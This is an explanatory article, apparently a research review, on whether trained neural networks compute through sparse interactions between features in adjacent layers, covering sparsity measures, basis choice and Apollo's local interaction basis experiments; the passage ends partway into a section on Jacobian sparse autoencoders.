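# Do trained neural networks compute through sparse interactions between features in successive layers? The experimental evidence

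## What sparse interaction between layers means and how it is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the new list to the next layer. These lists are the network's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents one thing, such as French text or the end of a word. Features in later layers depend on features in earlier ones, and experiments are needed to find out whether each depends on only a few of them or on thousands at once.

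### Layers, features and dictionaries

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this list. Attention sublayers use several attention heads in parallel to bring in information from the positions of earlier tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayers process each position separately. They multiply the list by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each result, and multiply by a second matrix.

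The state at any point in the network is a sum of contributions from earlier parts, so one can draw the network as a graph with those contributions as edges. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) count 6,302 nodes and about five million edges for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Their edges are the outputs of whole heads and whole MLPs, whereas a graph of features is more detailed and harder to construct.

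Single neurons (single coordinates of an activation list) tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. This works because few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere much with each other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It has a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ and learns to rebuild each activation list $\mathbf{x}$ from a few of them:

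$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its activation $s_j$ is zero on most inputs. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,000 dimensions for a layer and 32,000 latents for a dictionary as typical sizes. In most of its experiments, at most 32 latents are active at a time. The rebuilt list never matches the original exactly.

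SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP because a feature is usually a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with the transcoder, a wider MLP with few active hidden units that learns to imitate the original layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer version, whose latents also write to later layers. A transcoder replaces part of the network, whereas an SAE only redescribes the activations of the existing layers. Sparse connections found in a transcoder may therefore be absent from the original model, and someone has to show that the original works the same way.

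### The hypothesis, and why anyone cares

Interaction sparsity is the degree to which each feature depends on only a few features in an earlier layer. The hypothesis is that a trained network has a set of features, the same for all inputs, in which every later feature can be closely approximated from a handful of earlier ones.

Sparse interaction is different from activation sparsity, which SAEs have by design. Suppose 32 latents are active before an MLP and 32 after it. There are then 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible connections between active latents, and nothing in ordinary SAE training stops all of them from being strong. Every active latent before the MLP could therefore affect every active latent after it, even though few latents are active.

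Sparse interaction is easy to confuse with sparse activation when counting connections. A table of connections between two dictionaries of 32,000 latents has about a billion cells. On any one input, all but 1,024 of those cells are zero simply because the latents are off. Counting zeros across the whole table would give a sparsity of 99.9999%, but this would measure only activation sparsity. Farnik and colleagues avoid this by calculating percentages out of only those 1,024 cells.

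Whether a feature's connections count as sparse also depends on the range of inputs considered. A feature might depend on five earlier features in each sentence, but on a different five each time, and so have thousands of connections over a large body of text. Such a feature is hard to explain in general, even though it is easy to explain on a single prompt.

Farnik and colleagues draw a comparison with programming. A person can reason about a function that takes 5 arguments, but a function that uses 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if each argument has a clear meaning. Interpretable features are therefore not enough to make a network readable like source code.

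There is some theoretical reason to expect sparsity. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, which means that some of its parameters are redundant. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers two sources of redundancy in a plain ReLU network: activations that are linear combinations of one another, and neurons that switch on and off on exactly the same inputs. The paper shows that for every redundant parameter of these kinds, one can rewrite the network so that at least one pair of directions in adjacent layers has a weight of zero between them, and so does not interact. The number of interactions this is guaranteed to remove depends on how redundant the network is, and many may remain. The argument also assumes exact redundancy, which real networks only approach.

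Superposition makes interactions between layers less sparse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a toy network that must copy 100 features through a bottleneck of 20 dimensions. The matrix $W$ compresses the features, and the effective connections between input and output features are the entries of the 100-by-100 matrix $W^{T}W$. Perfect copying would require $W^{T}W$ to be the identity matrix, with 100 ones on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. But the identity has rank 100 and $W^{T}W$ has rank 20 at most, so if the network carries all 100 features, some of those 9,900 entries must be nonzero. Olah and colleagues call the unwanted entries interference weights. These weights carry signals, but they either contribute nothing to the task or make the result worse.

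When features overlap, we should not expect connections to be exactly zero, even if we have identified exactly the right features. The hypothesis worth testing is that few connections matter and the rest are weak but mostly nonzero. The result of that test depends on how we decide that a connection is weak.

### Three measures

The cheapest measure is the share of Jacobian entries above a threshold. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives

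$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial s^{\text{in}}_j}$$

where $s^{\text{in}}_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ before the layer and $s^{\text{out}}_i$ that of latent $i$ after it. Farnik and colleagues obtain it by decoding the input latents into activations, running the MLP on them and encoding the result with a second SAE. They then count entries larger than some small value, for instance 0.01, since active latents almost never have a derivative of exactly zero. A derivative describes only the effect of a small change. In the MLP they tested this mattered less than one might fear: when they lowered an input latent by a full 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the derivative nearly exactly predicted the change in the output for 97.7% of pairs.

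Another approach asks how concentrated influence is in the largest edges. This needs a score for each edge that takes account of how active the earlier feature really is. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use integrated gradients:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f(x)} d\alpha$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of earlier features on input $x$, and $F_i$ computes later feature $i$ from them. To calculate the score, one raises all the earlier features together from zero to their actual values, averages the slope of $F_i$ with respect to feature $j$ along the way, and multiplies by the final value of feature $j$. If $F_i$ is linear, the score is the weight times the activation. The root mean square of the scores over all inputs gives one number per edge for the whole dataset, whereas in a simple average positive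 and negative scores would cancel. Sorting the edges by this number then shows what share of the total the top 1% hold.

The most direct measure is the number of edges the network needs to preserve its behaviour, which researchers find by edge ablation. To cut the edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$, they compute the later layer twice, first with $j$ set to zero and then with $j$ intact. They then run the rest of the network using the value of $i$ from the first computation and the values of all other features in that layer from the second. They remove edges in bulk, weakest first, until accuracy or loss changes by more than a set tolerance.

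Edge ablation has weaknesses too. If the ranking is poor, an important edge is removed early and the final count is too high. The cuts can also put the network into states that never occur in normal use. Researchers also have to choose the tolerance. For two language models, *The Local Interaction Basis* allows the loss to rise by 0.1, which Bushnaq and colleagues themselves call arbitrary.

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a single tolerance by plotting how far the cut model's predictions drift from the original's as the number of surviving edges changes, then taking the area under the curve. It reports this area both raw and divided by the number of possible edges, because either figure can mislead. If two dictionaries of 100 latents have 500 edges that matter out of 10,000, the share is 5%. Adding 100 latents that never activate to each dictionary lowers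 the share to 1.25%, although the network and its working features are unchanged. Raw counts can make small dictionaries look sparse even when they are fully connected. Two such dictionaries of 20 latents have only 400 edges, so they would look sparser than the pair with 500.

### One row of 1,000 connections

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same connections are sparse. Suppose a later feature adds up signals from 1,000 earlier ones, through ten connections of size 1 and 990 of size 0.02. Suppose also that every earlier feature is active at strength 1, so that each connection's weight, derivative and attribution are equal.

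With the threshold at 0.01, all 1,000 connections count and the row is dense, but at 0.05 only ten count, or 1%, and the row is very sparse. Rescaling the row can change the result in the same way. If every connection shrinks to 40% of its size, the weak ones fall to 0.008 and the share above 0.01 drops from 100% to 1%, even though the connections' relative sizes haven't changed.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests common measures of sparsity against six criteria. As *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) describes them, one is that multiplying every entry by a constant should leave sparsity unchanged. Another, named after Robin Hood, is that moving some quantity from a large entry to a small one should reduce sparsity. A measure based on a fixed threshold fails both. Only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, meets all six,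 though Hoyer's measure is a close second.

However, the Gini index for the row of 1,000 depends on whether the sizes are squared first. With only two sizes of entry, the index equals the large entries' share of the total size minus their share of the number of entries. The ten large connections make up 10 of a total of 29.8, so the index is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33, which is fairly even. Researchers often square the sizes first. The 990 small connections then add up to 990 × 0.0004 = 0.396, compared with 10 for the large ones. This is about 4% of the squared weight, and the Gini index rises to 0.95.

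Which version is right depends on the signs of the weak signals. If all 990 have the same sign as the strong ones, they sum to 19.8, nearly twice the 10 that the strong connections supply. Keeping 90% of the feature's input then requires 851 edges, although ten are enough to keep 90% of the squared weight. A feature that switches on only when its input exceeds 15 would be on in the full network but off in the version with ten edges.

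If instead the weak signals have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around $0.02 \times \sqrt{990} \approx 0.6$. They then hardly matter, and squaring represents their effect more accurately. Neither a count of large derivatives nor a root mean square keeps the signs, so neither can distinguish these cases, but we can distinguish them by removing the weak signals and running the network.

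In a real model, a large weight can have little effect on the output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as roughly 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Its effect on the model's predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the token's most effective weights. Measured by size, the direct weights from "IN" to the output look dense, with a median about a third of the maximum. Their effects on the output fall off much more steeply, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

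Turner and colleagues found that deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect across the whole model raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss). They also estimated from a sample how much each weight lowers the loss on its own. About 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% account for 99%. Whether 2.43% is sparse again depends on what the weights are compared with. That percentage comes to about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

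How strictly one defines "preserved behaviour" matters at least as much. In ten language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Kervadec and colleagues needed about 0.1% of edges to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% to recover 40 to 60% of the probability the model spreads over possible tokens. Recovering more took roughly ten times as many edges. These edges connect model components, so the results are not direct evidence about features. But they show that a claim that a network "needs only 0.1% of its connections" means little without a description of the behaviour being preserved.

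### Why the choice of basis matters

The discussion above takes the features as given, but researchers choose them, and with enough freedom in that choice they can make almost any computation look sparse.

The simplest case is a single linear map. Let a layer compute

$$y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$$

Both outputs depend on both inputs, so all four connections are present. Now describe the inputs by their sum $u = x_1 + x_2$ and difference $v = x_1 - x_2$, and do the same for the outputs. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

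$$y_1 + y_2 = 3u, \qquad y_1 - y_2 = v$$

Each new output depends on exactly one new input, so two of the four connections are gone, but the layer still computes the same function. The same can be done for any matrix, because every matrix has a singular value decomposition, $M = U \Sigma V^{T}$, in which $U$ and $V$ are changes to new perpendicular axes and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. If we take the columns of $V$ as input features and those of $U$ as output features, any linear map, even one filled with random numbers, becomes a set of one-to-one connections.

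It would be odd to call that a discovery about the map. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues make the related point that a purely linear step passes variables on without computing anything new, and does not meaningfully increase the number of parameters the network effectively uses.

A real layer is not one linear map, though. Which ReLUs are on depends on the input, so each input has its own Jacobian. Suppose that on another input the same layer behaves as $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. In the original coordinates this is already sparse. In sums and differences it becomes

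$$y_1 + y_2 = 1.5u + 0.5v, \qquad y_1 - y_2 = 0.5u + 1.5v$$

and all four connections are back. No choice of perpendicular axes for the inputs and outputs makes both maps diagonal at once. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues note that the singular-vector basis for one data point always gives the sparsest interactions. Their method therefore stacks the Jacobians from all data points into one tall matrix and takes singular vectors of that. They describe the result as a guess at the best shared basis, with no proof that it is the sparsest.

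In a deeper network, the features at layer 2 are both the outputs of one step and the inputs to the next. The axes that diagonalise the step from layer 1 to layer 2 generally differ from those that diagonalise the step from layer 2 to layer 3, but layer 2 can have only one set of features. Sparsity is therefore informative about the network only if the same set of features has few connections to both the previous and the next layer, across many inputs.

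Dictionaries loosen these constraints again, because they have far more entries than the layer has dimensions. In the extreme case, the dictionaries before and after the layer would each have one latent for every sentence in the training data. Each later latent would depend on exactly one earlier latent, so the interactions would be perfectly sparse, but the description would be a lookup table that explains nothing and fails on new sentences.

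The freedom to choose a basis also limits what a negative result can show. Turner and colleagues point out that the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another, and they suspect that a better basis than theirs exists for their own tiny transformer. They may be right, but the hypothesis is hard to test if every dense result can be explained away by supposing that a sparser basis exists, so the evidence has to come mostly from positive results.

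### What to ask of each experiment

Each of the experiments needs answers to the same four questions before one can compare its numbers with anyone else's.

- Which basis did the researchers use? Principal components, SAE latents, transcoder latents and pieces of weight matrices leave different amounts of room for making connections look sparse. It also matters whether the features stay fixed over all inputs or only have to fit one task or one prompt.
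- Which baseline did they compare it with? "Needs 10% of edges" is impressive if an ordinary basis needs 80% and unimpressive if it needs 12%. A stricter baseline is a randomised control, the same analysis on a network with its weights re-initialised at random; Farnik and colleagues ran one and found sparser Jacobians in the trained network.
- What did the description leave out? Edges between latents account only for the part of the activations that the dictionary rebuilds. If the remainder does real work in the network, a sparse graph may owe its tidiness to the omission.
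- Did the researchers find the sparsity or train it in? As Fillingham and colleagues stress, SAEs that learn each layer separately have no incentive towards few connections, and may split one feature into several in the next layer and so create edges that the network does not have. A training penalty on connections has the opposite bias: it can produce dictionaries with sparse links whether or not the network's own computation has that form. When researchers train the language model itself under such a constraint, the outcome shows that a sparse network can do the job, which is a different matter from how ordinary networks do it.

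## The local interaction basis on small networks and on language models

In May 2024 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a test of the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a change of basis alone, with no dictionary or extra training, can make a network's interactions sparse. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues set out the theory in one paper, and *The Local Interaction Basis* tested it on four networks. The basis did fairly well on the two small networks and badly on the two language models. Bushnaq and colleagues summarise the outcome as mostly negative.

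The local interaction basis (LIB) has at most as many features as the layer has dimensions, so it cannot represent superposition. The group chose this restriction because they wanted to start from the simplest version of the theory and to try an approach that could work even if the rest of the field was wrong about dictionaries.

### Redundant weights as the starting point

The motivation came from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models with redundant parameters. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The theory predicts that training tends to find solutions around which this volume shrinks slowly as $\epsilon$ falls, and that these solutions generalise better.

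Suppose a network has three weights and its loss is $w_1^2$. Then $w_1$ must stay within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of zero while the other two weights can take any value, so $V$ shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss were $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$, $V$ would shrink like $\epsilon^{3/2}$. Doubling the exponent gives the number of weights that affect the loss, one in the first case and three in the second. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call this number the effective parameter count.

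Redundancy makes a network harder to interpret. If a weight can take any value without changing the output, its trained value is meaningless, but the weight still appears as a connection in the diagram.

Such weights are easy to characterise in a plain ReLU network. The derivative of an output with respect to the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is the activation of $j$ times the sensitivity of the output to the input of $i$. If activations never vary along some direction, every weight from that direction to the next layer is free, which gives one free weight for each neuron in that layer. If the output does not respond to some direction in the next layer, the weights into that direction are also free, at least for small changes. A basis that leaves out redundancy therefore has to account for both activations and gradients.

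To turn this into a method, Bushnaq and colleagues assumed they could average activations and gradients separately and treat the layers one at a time. They call both assumptions strong.

Their proof that removing redundancy removes interactions covers dependent activations and neurons that switch on and off together, but the basis they tested deals with dependent activations and dependent gradients. So the proof does not guarantee that this basis has sparse interactions in a network with ReLUs, and they had to test this experimentally.

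### Building the basis

Construction starts at the last layer and works backwards, because the features of each layer depend on those already chosen for the layer after it. At the last layer, Bushnaq and colleagues use principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. At every earlier layer they do the following:

1. Subtract the average activation and rotate onto the principal components.
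2. Drop directions with almost no variance.
3. Rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1, a step called whitening.
4. For every input, compute the Jacobian from these whitened directions to the finished features of the next layer, and stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix.
5. Rotate onto the right singular vectors of that matrix, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them over the whole dataset. Drop those with almost no effect.
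6. Multiply each direction by its singular value, so that the size of a feature reflects how much it matters to the next layer.

As a formula, the new features are

$$\hat{\mathbf{f}} = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U H\, \mathbf{f}$$

Reading from the right, $H$ subtracts the mean, $U$ rotates onto the principal components, and $(D^{1/2})^{+}$ divides each by its standard deviation and removes the dead ones. $V$ and $\Lambda$ come from the Jacobians $J(x)$ over $n$ inputs:

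$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x), \qquad M = V^{T}\Lambda V$$

Whitening spreads the activations equally in every direction, and the second rotation, $V$, leaves them equally spread. One can therefore choose $V$ to suit the gradients without undoing the first step.

A small example shows how this differs from ordinary principal components. Let a layer have two uncorrelated activations, $a$ with standard deviation 10 and $b$ with standard deviation 0.1, and let the next layer compute $y = 0.01a + 5b$. Principal components put $a$ first because its standard deviation is a hundred times that of $b$. Whitening rescales both to unit standard deviation, which gives $y = 0.1a' + 0.5b'$, so $b$ matters five times as much as $a$. The next layer responds only to this mixture of the two, so LIB keeps a single feature, equal to $y$, and drops the direction perpendicular to it,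 leaving one edge instead of two.

In a network with no nonlinearities this works all the way through, and the theory paper proves that every step between layers becomes diagonal.

Bushnaq and colleagues first had to rewrite the transformer as a single chain of layers. Its residual stream runs alongside the attention and MLP sublayers, so in their version each layer also copies the residual stream from its input to its output. Layer norm divides all the activations by a common scale, which would connect every feature to every other, so they made the variance a separate feature.

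### Scoring and cutting the edges

Each edge's weight is the root mean square of its integrated-gradients attribution. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this score because no other score has all of a certain list of properties, including completeness, which means that the attributions to a later feature add up to that feature's value.

In a transformer, a feature at one token can affect features at later tokens. Write $A_{ij}^{st}(x)$ for the attribution from feature $j$ at position $t$ to feature $i$ at position $s$. For texts of $T$ tokens the edge weight is then

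$$E_{ij} = \left(\frac{1}{nT}\sum_x\sum_{s=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{ij}^{st}(x)\Big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Influences from different earlier positions can cancel, because the formula adds them before squaring.

Taking gradients for every pair of positions requires a lot of computation, so the group multiplied the later positions by random signs and took the gradient of their sum. The square of this gradient has the right average, and one random draw per text was enough. The estimate is exact for MLPs, where positions do not interact, and for attention its error was small compared with the error from using a limited amount of text.

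Edge ablation also takes a lot of compute. Each feature in the later layer has a different set of inputs ablated, so a single trial can require a separate partial run of the network for each of these features. Bushnaq and colleagues used binary search to find the cut-off, which took 10 to 20 trials.

They cut the edges between one pair of layers at a time and left the rest of the network intact, so the counts for each pair do not show that the network would still work with edges cut between all pairs at once.

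### Modular addition and CIFAR-10

The first network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. It is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. The group trained five copies from different random seeds, and all five reached 100% accuracy on sums left out of training.

Modular addition is a good test case because earlier researchers had worked out how networks compute it. The network represents numbers as positions on circles and gives each candidate answer $a$ a score like $\cos(2\pi(x+y-a)/113)$, which is highest when $a$ is correct. It combines several frequencies, which widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others. A good basis should give each frequency its own features, with few edges between features of different frequencies.

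The network had to keep 99.9% accuracy after edges were cut. Across the attention sublayer, LIB needed fewer edges than principal components in all five copies. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three copies and more in the other two. In the copy with seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, whereas connecting every pair of features between two layers of width 128 would take 16,384. Interactions in this network are sparse, but the choice of LIB explains only part of this, since principal components sometimes did as well or better.

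LIB was better than principal components at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. In the layer between attention and MLP, Bushnaq and colleagues found around 14 unused features among the first 25 principal components of each copy, against 3 for LIB. But LIB's features were not consistently purer. The two bases tied in three copies on the number of leading features that owe over 90% of their variance to a single frequency, while principal components had more in one copy (16 to 14) and LIB had more in another (13 to 5). An algorithm for finding modules in the graph separated the frequencies in one hand-picked copy, did so unreliably in the others, and found nothing in the language models.

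The second small network classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. It has two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons, and the group again trained five copies. LIB had its best result here, needing fewer edges than principal components did between every pair of layers in every copy. About 25 edges per pair were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Between the two hidden layers, that is 0.7% of the 3,600 possible edges.

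LIB also found one direction in each layer that captures nearly all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several directions. Used alone as a classifier, the direction in the final layer gets an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole model. (AUROC is the chance that a random animal scores higher than a random vehicle, so 0.5 is guessing.) The true label explains only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the group tested whether the rest was noise. They replaced each image's value with the average for its correct category, and accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is expected because the replacement supplies part of the answer, but the result does show that the later computation uses the direction as they thought.

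However, this network was an easy test. Its accuracy of 46.6% to 48.4% is not far above the 41% that logistic regression gets from the raw pixels, and convolutional networks reached 87% years ago. A fully linear network with ten outputs would need at most ten edges per step in this basis, because LIB makes linear steps diagonal and only ten directions can affect the outputs. This network needs 25 edges and beats a linear one by about seven points, so it may be sparse mainly because it is nearly linear.

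### GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M

GPT2-small has 85 million parameters by the paper's count, 12 layers and a residual stream of width 768. TinyStories-1M, which generates simple children's stories, has about a million parameters, 8 layers and a residual stream of width 64. For both models, Bushnaq and colleagues removed edges until the loss rose by 0.1.

In GPT2-small, 80 to 95% of the edges were removable with both LIB and principal components. LIB did slightly better in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. The paper's online summary is more negative than the paper itself and reports no gain in sparsity on GPT2-small. In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than principal components in all attention and MLP layers. The improvement was on the order of going from 80% of edges removable to 90%, which halves the number that have to stay.

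The directions in GPT2-small were hard to interpret. The first four track position in the text, and position explains about 97% of their variance. One marks the very first token, one rises steadily along the sequence, and two rise and fall like waves. Principal component analysis gives much the same four. The group also looked at a random selection of the other directions and could make little sense of them. Direction 105 responds most to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also to texts that don't fit this pattern. The strongest examples for direction 109 are mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, with some surnames that start with H. Neither interpretation predicts how direction 109 behaves at moderate activations.

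The interaction graph was not much better. Layer norm gave mostly one-to-one connections, as expected, because it only rescales apart from the shared variance. In the attention layer that the group examined closely, two of the position features connected to most output features, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The group could make little sense of the other attention and MLP edges, which they describe as relatively dense.

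### Why 80 to 95% removable still counted as dense

Even when a network can lose 90% of its edges, each feature may still depend on many others. If a later feature in GPT2-small can receive edges from 768 earlier ones, and 5 to 20% of those edges have to stay, it depends on 38 to 154 earlier features on average. Nobody can follow an explanation with 154 parts, especially when most of the parts have no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues did not pursue a better result on GPT2-small because they judged that even raising the removable share of edges from 80% to 90% would not allow a different kind of interpretability work.

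TinyStories-1M has 64 features in the earlier layer, so keeping 10% of the interactions leaves about six inputs per feature, which a person could follow. The larger model keeps a similar share, but because it is wider, a reader has to follow more than ten times as many inputs per feature.

The tolerance was also generous, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not regard a rise of 0.1 as inessential. In nats, that rise lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 10% on (geometric) average. When Turner and colleagues removed 70% of the direct weights in their tiny transformer, the loss rose by a tenth as much. The 0.1 is also for thinning a single step. GPT2-small has 24 attention and MLP sublayers, so if the increases added up, thinning all of them would raise the loss by 2.4 nats and divide the probability of the correct token by about 11. The true figure could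 be higher or lower, but a graph thinned at every layer would probably not represent the model faithfully.

Average loss is also a poor measure of rare abilities. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that one might destroy 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 (the groups of connected features that perform its various tasks) without changing its outputs much, because the remaining 5% could still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. He expects the same damage to harm GPT-2 more. Some of the edges that count as removable may therefore matter for rare kinds of text.

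Some of the counted edges, on the other hand, only copy information. Each layer in the rewritten transformer copies the residual stream across, and if the bases before and after the layer do not line up, this copy shows up as many edges, which would make the network look denser than it is. It is therefore hard to say how much of the remaining 5 to 20% is copying and how much is computation.

The test also had no randomised control. Its only baseline was principal components, which shows whether LIB beats a standard basis but not whether training made the interactions sparse. Activations usually vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most, so many edges will be weak in either basis, and one could probably remove a large share of them from an untrained network too. A randomly initialised model has no useful accuracy or loss to preserve, but one could measure how much its outputs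 change as one removes edges. Without that measurement for comparison, the 80 to 95% figure is hard to interpret as evidence for or against sparsity in trained language models.

### Where the failure might lie

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their central assumption was wrong for language models, and that these models have more features than dimensions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a layer of width 768 holds 5,000 features, and each depends on exactly five features in the layer before. A basis has at most 768 directions, so each direction has to carry six or seven features even if the features are spread evenly. Together those depend on about 33 earlier features, which could lie along 33 different directions, or 4% of the total. With 32,000 features, the same calculation gives about 208 earlier features per direction, and if these are assigned to directions at random,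 they occupy just under a quarter of them. Interactions this sparse between features would then look like a graph that keeps 4 to 24% of its edges.

The experiment's result is close to that range, but this is weak support, because moderately dense interactions between exactly 768 features would look the same. Better evidence for the group's explanation comes from outside the test. They mention that they subjectively found SAE features easier to interpret than LIB's, as one would expect if superposition is real.

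Too little data may also explain why LIB did worse on GPT2-small than on TinyStories-1M. Bushnaq and colleagues computed Jacobians on 512,000 tokens for GPT2-small, which took about 24 hours of GPU time, and on 10 million for TinyStories-1M. That is roughly 670 tokens per dimension for GPT2-small and 156,000 for TinyStories-1M. They say they can't tell whether model size or dataset size made the difference. Using 10 million tokens for GPT2-small would have taken about 470 GPU-hours if compute time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. That was feasible, but they skipped it because they expected even a success to be of little use. More data might well have closed part of the gap, but it could not have made the position features less dominant or given the basis more than 768 directions.

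The rotation may also be at fault. Singular vectors pick out directions to which the next layer responds strongly on average, and these need not be directions with few connections. A fairer test of whether any ordinary basis is sparse would search over rotations for the one with the fewest important edges. Using gradients of the final output instead of the next layer made almost no difference on the modular addition network with seed 0, where this version needed 131 and 82 edges, compared with LIB's 133 and 82. A reader of the group's summary wondered whether saturated attention was to blame, because when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes have no effect and the gradient misses the connection. The reply was that gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline gave similar results.

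Using gradients at all was probably a sound choice. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later essay on LessWrong, argues that one layer's activations cannot reveal which features the model uses. A layer might store "red square" as one feature or as "red" plus "square", and one may have to check what later layers use to tell which. The essay lists joint principal components of activations and gradients among the few techniques that use information about later layers.

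Finally, the computation in GPT2-small may be dense, with no hidden basis or dictionary in which each feature has only a few inputs. The LIB experiment does not rule this out. A larger dictionary might also fail where a basis did, since Bushnaq has argued that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations. Superposition remains the most likely of the four explanations, mainly because of results from dictionaries in other work, but this experiment did not test it against the others.

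Bushnaq and colleagues hoped to extend the method to overcomplete bases, which have more features than dimensions. This would require training a dictionary, because a matrix with 768 columns has at most 768 right singular vectors. The closest later work is probably by Farnik and colleagues, who train overcomplete dictionaries before and after an MLP with a penalty on the Jacobian between them. Apollo's own researchers turned from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) names degeneracy in the loss landscape as its direct inspiration, and looks for parts of the weights that can be removed on some inputs without changing what the network does.

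## Jacobians between dictionary features in trained and randomised language models

Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs before and after an MLP and measured the derivatives between their latents. Unlike Apollo's experiment, theirs used dictionaries with more features than dimensions and included a comparison with a network whose weights are random. The connections were sparser in the trained language model than in the random one. This is better evidence that training produces sparse interactions than anything in the LIB experiments. But Farnik and colleagues counted connections above a fixed size, and that count also falls when all the connections shrink together.

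### Two dictionaries around one MLP

A Jacobian SAE is a pair of SAEs that learn together, one from the inputs of an MLP and one from its outputs. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Let $e_x$ and $d_x$ be the encoder and decoder of the input SAE, $e_y$ the encoder of the output SAE, and $f$ the MLP. The function from input latents to output latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

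Reading from the right, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ most active latents and sets the rest to zero, and the other three functions decode them, run the MLP and encode its output. The input SAE never has more than $k$ active latents, so $\tau_k$ leaves them unchanged, but it does affect the derivatives. Without it, the Jacobian would include the effect of switching on an extra latent, which this kind of SAE cannot do.

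The pair learns by minimising

$$\text{loss} = E_x + E_y + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the mean squared errors in reconstructing the MLP's inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and outputs $\mathbf{y}$. The third term is the average absolute derivative between active latents, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The experiments use $\lambda = 0$ as the baseline, where the two SAEs learn independently, as ordinary SAEs do.

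A penalty on absolute values, called an L1 penalty, pushes small and large derivatives toward zero equally hard. Weak connections therefore end up close to zero, while strong ones remain if they are needed for the reconstruction. A penalty on squares would mostly shrink the strong connections. In *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the work, Farnik mentions experiments with about a dozen other penalties. One, SCAD, did slightly better, but the group kept L1 because it is simpler.

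The first design fed the input SAE's reconstruction through the MLP and trained the output SAE on the result. This made training unstable, because every change to the input SAE also changed the output SAE's training data. In the final version, the output SAE is trained on the MLP's outputs on its original inputs.

### Computing the derivatives

Training requires the Jacobian at every step. For a batch of 1,000 tokens and two dictionaries of 32,000 latents each, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries in total, so Farnik and colleagues compute only the 1,024 entries per token that link active latents.

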